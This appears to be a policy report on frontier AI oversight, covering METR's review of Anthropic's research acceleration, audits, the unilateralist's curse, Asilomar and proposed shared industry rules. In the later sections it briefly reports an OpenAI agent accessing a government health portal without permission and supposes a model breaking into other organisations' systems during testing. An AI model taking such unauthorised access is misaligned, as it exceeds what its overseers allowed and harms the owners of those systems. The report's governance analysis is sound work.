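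METR is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for assessing risks, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, but much of METR's work depends on that access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

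### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination so far is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It began before the September promises and is separate from the embedded programme. This matters for review because a committee has half as long to prepare for each new danger if models improve twice as fast.

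Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training methods, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews, according to METR's report, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR had requested.

METR mainly used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. It found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought that most of the acceleration came from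 using AI in research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought and partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

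The index is limited because it covers tasks that are easy to grade, while real research is messier. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. In METR's favour, thezvi reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result went against its earlier view.

METR also compared Anthropic's August public risk report with a private version and other internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outside check should catch this kind of error, which readers of the public report could not have found themselves. METR's earlier review of the February risk report also had an effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version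 along lines the two had discussed.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

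McCandlish's second reason describes a real information hazard. The first is an ordinary business interest, and readers cannot tell which reason applies to each cut. Anthropic could have labelled the cuts accordingly and let a government body or a second evaluator read the full report of about 100 pages. thezvi would go further and have Congress demand it.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

All these arrangements depend on an invitation that a company can withdraw. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to outside auditors, is also voluntary. Illinois, however, will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

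An auditor who visits each year on a known date with a fixed list can compare one year with the next and one company with another. But yearly visits are too infrequent for AI models, and staff have time to tidy up before each one. An evaluator embedded in the company can see a safeguard fail in the week it happens, but may focus on whatever seems urgent. A company would benefit from having both and giving the auditor the evaluator's notes.

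How well an audit works will depend largely on who selects the auditor. Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their financial accounts, and those firms have sometimes been slow to challenge a valuable client. AI safety is also harder to audit because policies still differ from one company to the next, whereas accountants have detailed shared standards to test against.

### Capture, secrecy and security

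Outsiders who work in a company's offices may come to think like its employees, hope for a job there, or fear losing access if they are too critical. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers said their main conclusions had survived. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent evaluations, wide access and protection for evaluators against company retaliation. Evaluators would be under less pressure if they had fixed terms, if they were banned from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards, and if the company had to give a public reason for ending an evaluation early.

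Evaluators also create a security risk, because each one is another way for thieves or rivals to reach a laboratory's secrets. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later they probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If evaluators work on the laboratory's own computers and keep the data there, as they can under Anthropic's arrangement, a break-in at the evaluator's office reveals much less. The companies have also discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but discourage staff from speaking freely. Evaluators therefore need the right to interview staff privately.

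Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that they cannot read everything, but checking a random sample would help a lot. The large company in the earlier example does 460 reviews a year, each taking 20 hours. Repeating 46 of them, chosen at random, would take about 920 hours, or half of one person's year. If a tenth of the reviews had a serious flaw, the chance of missing every flawed one would be under 1%. If only five were flawed, it would be about 60%. Six people can therefore find out whether a process is generally sound, but they will often miss a single bad decision, even one that leads to a disaster.

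Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Krell replies that the comparison counts against the company, because banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. A bank also cannot legally refuse or choose its examiners, and regulators can order it to change. METR can only publish what it finds, though bank examiners have less freedom to do that because their reports are mostly confidential.

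Even legal powers are not enough if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. WPXI reports that Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators and outside testing. Until it does, a laboratory can give its evaluators more influence by promising to answer each finding in writing within 30 days and to keep the affected work paused if it misses the deadline.

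## How laboratories come to share the same rules

Suppose ten laboratories could each carry out the same harmful project, and each has a review committee that independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. If one laboratory is enough to start an epidemic, the risk to the public depends on that 40% chance rather than on a single committee's 5% error rate.

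The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people want the same good outcome, any of them can act alone, and the consequences fall on everyone. The most optimistic person then decides for the group, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winning bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

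The 40% figure holds only if the committees' mistakes are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by another no more likely. Real committees read the same papers and use the same tests, so they may share some mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be 5%. The true figure probably lies between the two. But even a moderate number of independent mistakes limits what one careful laboratory can achieve. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, for example, other groups built their own versions within months.

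### Acting less alone

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. The parties can apply it by sharing their evidence and discussing it before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can consider why nobody else has gone ahead and lower its own estimate of the work's value. They can also defer to the group, for instance by voting or letting one institution decide for everyone.

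Sharing the decision helps more than separate caution does. To bring the joint risk back down to 5%, each of the ten committees would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate of an already good committee. If the project needed approval from at least six of the ten, the chance of a wrong approval would be about three in a million. That figure is far too optimistic for real committees because it also assumes that they err independently, but a vote would still catch mistakes that only one or two of them make.

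Laboratories could also keep a joint register of projects they have refused. A committee about to approve a project would then learn if others had refused a similar one, and could ask them why. Because the register would list dangerous ideas, a trusted outside body should hold it and reveal only that a similar case exists and whom to call.

Giving every laboratory a veto makes it less likely that a bad project will go ahead, but it can also block good work. If a project needs the consent of all ten laboratories, and each independently objects to a good project 5% of the time, about 40% of good projects will be blocked.

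When many laboratories could do the same work, caution by each one blocks fewer good projects than it might seem. Even if each of the ten refused half of all good projects, the chance that all ten would refuse the same one is about one in 1,000, again assuming they decide independently. The loss is greater when only one laboratory has the necessary skill, or when a whole field shares a prejudice against an idea that later proves right. For these reasons, shared rules should cover only projects whose harm could spread beyond the laboratory and would be hard to undo.

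### Asilomar

Biologists agreed on shared rules for recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce its request, but researchers apparently followed it.

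In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause with rules that matched containment to each experiment's estimated risk. They wanted both physical barriers, such as ventilated cabinets, and biological ones, meaning bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

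The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Laboratories that wanted NIH funding had to comply. NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Starting strictly and relaxing later worked because the rules still allowed the research that produced this evidence.

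Historians and some participants doubt that other fields can easily copy this. In 1975 the field was small, and most of its members worked at universities on public money, so one funder could enforce the rules. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions had been able to speak freely, but that many now work for companies. Genentech, the first big company based on the technique, was not founded until 1976, whereas AI laboratories already sell the product that a pause would delay.

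The organisers at Asilomar also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright criticises how the debate narrowed to laboratory safety, a question biologists could claim to answer themselves. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible within four days. An AI meeting that discussed only how to isolate test environments might succeed for the same reason, but it would leave open whether anyone should build the most powerful models.

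The hazard also turned out to be small. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop for a few months, but nobody found out whether the agreement would have survived a serious accident or a rival who ignored it.

### Six routes for a rule

**Funders' conditions** brought the Asilomar rules to most American laboratories. Such conditions work quickly because researchers who ignore them lose their grants, but they do not reach companies funded by sales and investment.

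**Journals and conferences** can refuse to publish. In February 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they should change or reject a paper if its likely harm outweighed its benefits. They did not set out a method for judging this, and eight years later *Science* and *Nature* held the bird flu papers while a government board advised on them. Like the NeurIPS impact statements, this review usually happens only after the research is finished.

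**Professional codes** describe the conduct scientists expect of one another. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, produced the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* in 2021. Under its ten principles, scientists should consider possible misuse at every stage of research, and institutions should supervise the work. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for responsible life-science research is broader, with tasks for governments, funders, publishers and laboratories. Neither document is binding, but a university can make the wording binding on its staff by copying it into their employment contracts.

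Industry bodies set conditions for their members. Companies that make DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to check orders and customers using a common procedure. If a member turns a buyer away, the buyer can still try a company outside the consortium.

Staff who change employers take habits with them, and even people who turn a job down can have an effect. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Almost every time, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. As thezvi points out, recruits may exaggerate to please a new employer. Employees of rival companies also compare views directly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which reproduces the public list of signatories to the open letter on slowing development,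 shows that by late July the letter had 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Employees can now use the list to see who at other companies shares their worry.

**Law** reaches companies that would never adopt the rules voluntarily, though it often starts as one of the other routes. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a California bill that would make DNA companies follow federal screening standards, turning an industry practice into a legal requirement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's statement of its policy aims, Lehane (2026) uses the term "reverse federalism" for a related process in which several states adopt similar safeguards and Congress eventually makes them national.

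### From opinion to commitments

AI laboratories began with much less agreement on paper than biologists had. In a survey published in May 2023, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and other organisations what the leading laboratories should do. The 51 who answered considered 50 statements. For each of five practices, 98% agreed:

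- assessing risk before deployment
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- letting outsiders audit models
- restricting how customers may use models
- red teaming, meaning attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

The survey recorded what people thought laboratories should do, not what laboratories did. All five practices mainly concern finished or nearly finished models, and by 2026 such models had caused harm before release.

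Companies then began to write down capability thresholds, with promises attached that included delaying a model if necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these promises "if-then commitments". By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. The companies set most of the thresholds themselves, "with little explanation of how they were arrived at". Karnofsky suggests pairing each threshold with the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such tests are expensive, but two laboratories that both ran one could compare their results.

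### Where shared AI rules stand

By early December 2026, AI laboratories had several overlapping arrangements and proposals.

| Arrangement | What it asks of a laboratory's own review | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Compare methods and share warnings with other members | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Follow common standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Nobody has announced any powers of enforcement |
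| White House accord | Set up internal controls and a safety team, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee check compliance | No |
| EU code of practice | Write down how the company assesses risk, and judge the risk acceptable before a model goes on the market | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind it binds |
| Pachocki's shared limits (proposed) | Stop at an agreed level until monitoring improves | No |
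| Amodei's waiting period (proposed) | Keep a new frontier model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days | Only if it becomes law |

#### Industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and its members share information about threats. A review committee can use the guidance to compare its methods with those of other companies, but the Forum does not approve or reject projects.

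The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch a stronger body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its functions would include setting standards for reporting safety incidents and accrediting auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan. It would also spell out how laboratories should keep the safety promises they have already made. If it succeeds, "adequate safeguards" would mean the same thing to the review committees of all three companies. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to the US government's testing centre, which some members consider too small for the job.

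The three companies are modelling their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. FINRA's power comes from the law. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it, a federal agency supervises it, and a firm that it expels can no longer do most of its business. An AI company could leave the new authority after a decision it disliked and go on selling its models.

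The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected publicly. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

#### The White House accord

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the September accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers more companies than the planned standards body, including two whose leaders had resisted new rules.

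At a meeting on 3 December, the companies accepted deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will monitor its models so that they do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

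These steps would fill gaps at a company that has no such committee. But the minimum standards are internal, so six companies could each adopt a different set and all comply. An auditor hired within four weeks is also unlikely to be ready to judge any of those standards by January. The accord will do more to create shared rules if the companies publish their standards, because outsiders could then see which are weakest.

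#### The European code

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. A company that signs agrees to write a safety framework, assess serious risks during development and before putting a model on the market, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also say who in the company is responsible for managing and overseeing the risk, and send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code comes closer than any other current arrangement to requiring a review committee.

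The duties in the AI Act are binding whether or not a company signs the code. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they are meeting those duties, while other companies have to show it by other means. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the duties in August 2026. The duties apply to models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally may not be covered.

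#### Pachocki's shared limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely continuations.

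Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the figures OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

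A company can predict a model's perplexity before training it, which makes the measure practical for internal review. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final score from much smaller models. A committee could therefore apply a shared limit before pretraining, when it has no finished model to test.

The measure also leaves out the training that follows pretraining, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-5.2 scored much the same as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and could do far more because of that later training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal. Scores also vary with the test data and with how a model divides text into pieces, so companies would need a common scoring method and a common test text that none of them had trained on, preferably held by an outsider. Pachocki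 does allow for "other measurements", which could include tests of the finished model.

His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A committee could not use the limit to refuse anything until developers specify those details. The outlet reported no response from any other laboratory.

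#### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build stronger ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A legal requirement would remove the main commercial reason for keeping the wait short, because a company that waited would not fall behind rivals bound by the same law. Like Anthropic's rule, a legally required wait would not by itself require any review, but the law could add compulsory tests and let a regulator extend the wait.

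Such a number might change, as the length of an earlier waiting period did. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft executive order of May 2026 would have given the US government 90 days to examine powerful models before release. Trump delayed signing it after industry objections, and the final order allowed 30 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the federal process as voluntary, unlike the binding duties in California and Europe.

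### What the companies want in law

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that voluntary rules are not enough. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft law, as summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would make developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Developers would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates and assigns evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The law would also let the government block a risky model.

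Lehane asks Congress for mandatory rules that depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier. If an OpenAI model broke into another organisation's systems during development or testing and read or changed protected material, OpenAI would also have to tell that organisation promptly. Governments would set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

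Companies can also meet a legal duty without changing how they work. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring companies to submit the documents their own committees used.

Other countries are also taking steps. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia announced mandatory duties for frontier AI developers on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent accessed a government health statistics portal without permission. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027 that would create a dedicated regulator and require rapid incident reports and independent evaluation of models. Britain so far has only a set of principles, which AI executives helped to write and King Charles III presented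 on 4 December. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) notes that they were not designed to shape future regulation.

### Competition law

Biologists could agree to a pause in 1974 without considering antitrust law, but AI companies are competitors, and US law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by three companies not to train a model beyond a certain level could look like an agreement to hold back a better product.

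Good intentions do not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and it leaves exceptions to Congress. Technical safety standards are usually lawful if companies write them openly and do not use them to fix prices or shut out rivals. Companies can therefore share a test method fairly safely, but they risk breaking the law if they agree on a release date.

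A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would help a little. It would create a narrow exemption for AI laboratories that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). As described there, the exemption would not cover an agreement to slow down, which Pachocki's limits would require.

Companies have two safer options in the meantime. A company can announce its own limit and let others copy it without any agreement, as Anthropic did with its delay to pretraining. Companies can also ask the government to impose the limit, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. This is one of the better arguments for making the waiting period a legal duty.

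### Companies that stay out

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no outside body should govern them. It declined to sign the European code in 2025. It did sign the White House accord, which is consistent with this position because the accord leaves the standards to each company.

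How much it matters that one company stays out depends on how careful that company is. If nine of the ten laboratories in the earlier example make a single joint decision, with a 5% chance of error, and the tenth decides alone with the same chance, the risk that someone goes ahead falls from 40% to about 10%. If the tenth has a 30% chance of error, the risk is still about 34%. A voluntary body removes the mistakes its members would have made separately, but it may achieve less than its members' share of the market suggests, because the companies least willing to accept a rule may also be the least careful.

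Chinese laboratories would not belong to the planned standards body, and most American laws would not apply to them. Amodei gives this as a reason against a full halt because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this less of a worry. The objection is strongest against a long pause, but it is a poor reason to refuse rules on sandboxes or incident reports, which reduce a laboratory's lead only slightly.

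The Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the 16 companies that promised frameworks in 2024, and in December of that year 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Outsiders have even less evidence about whether Chinese companies keep their promises than about whether American companies do. An agreement between China and the United States would therefore need verification, such as tracking advanced chips and checking what their owners use them for. Rules on internal review are harder to verify than limits on computing power, because a committee leaves no trace that an inspector could see from outside.

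The Tianjin guidelines show that Chinese and American institutions can still write a common text when relations are poor. The institutions agreed on general principles for individual scientists, which threatened nobody's commercial or military position. AI laboratories could start with something similarly modest, such as a phone number for warning the other side and a shared list of incidents that should stop a test.

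### Who writes the rules

Critics told Mills that the September proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI were partly a way to protect large companies from smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, is among the public sceptics. 李 reports similar worries that the planned standards body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who publish their models openly. Those developers and Meta will probably avoid the expense of evaluation in the first round, but they could later be held to standards their competitors wrote.

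One precedent comes from the national electrical code, a safety code written by a private association. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law. The companies had followed the association's voting rules, so fair procedures alone had not protected the code.

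OpenAI answers the charge by proposing to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier from the rules it wants. That addresses the expense but not the influence of the companies that draft the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law described preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, tests and assessors the system would depend on. Preemption means that federal rules would override state rules. A company would benefit from that immediately, whereas thresholds may one day stop it from releasing a product. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

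A rule can benefit large companies and also make the public safer, so their support for it is only weak evidence against it. Their willingness to accept a disadvantage is more informative. For example, OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress when it published its perplexity figures, and a 90-day wait would delay Anthropic's own research. A standards body could protect itself further by giving most votes to people who do not work for AI companies, publishing the evidence for each threshold, and letting a company that fails an assessment appeal to someone other than its rivals.
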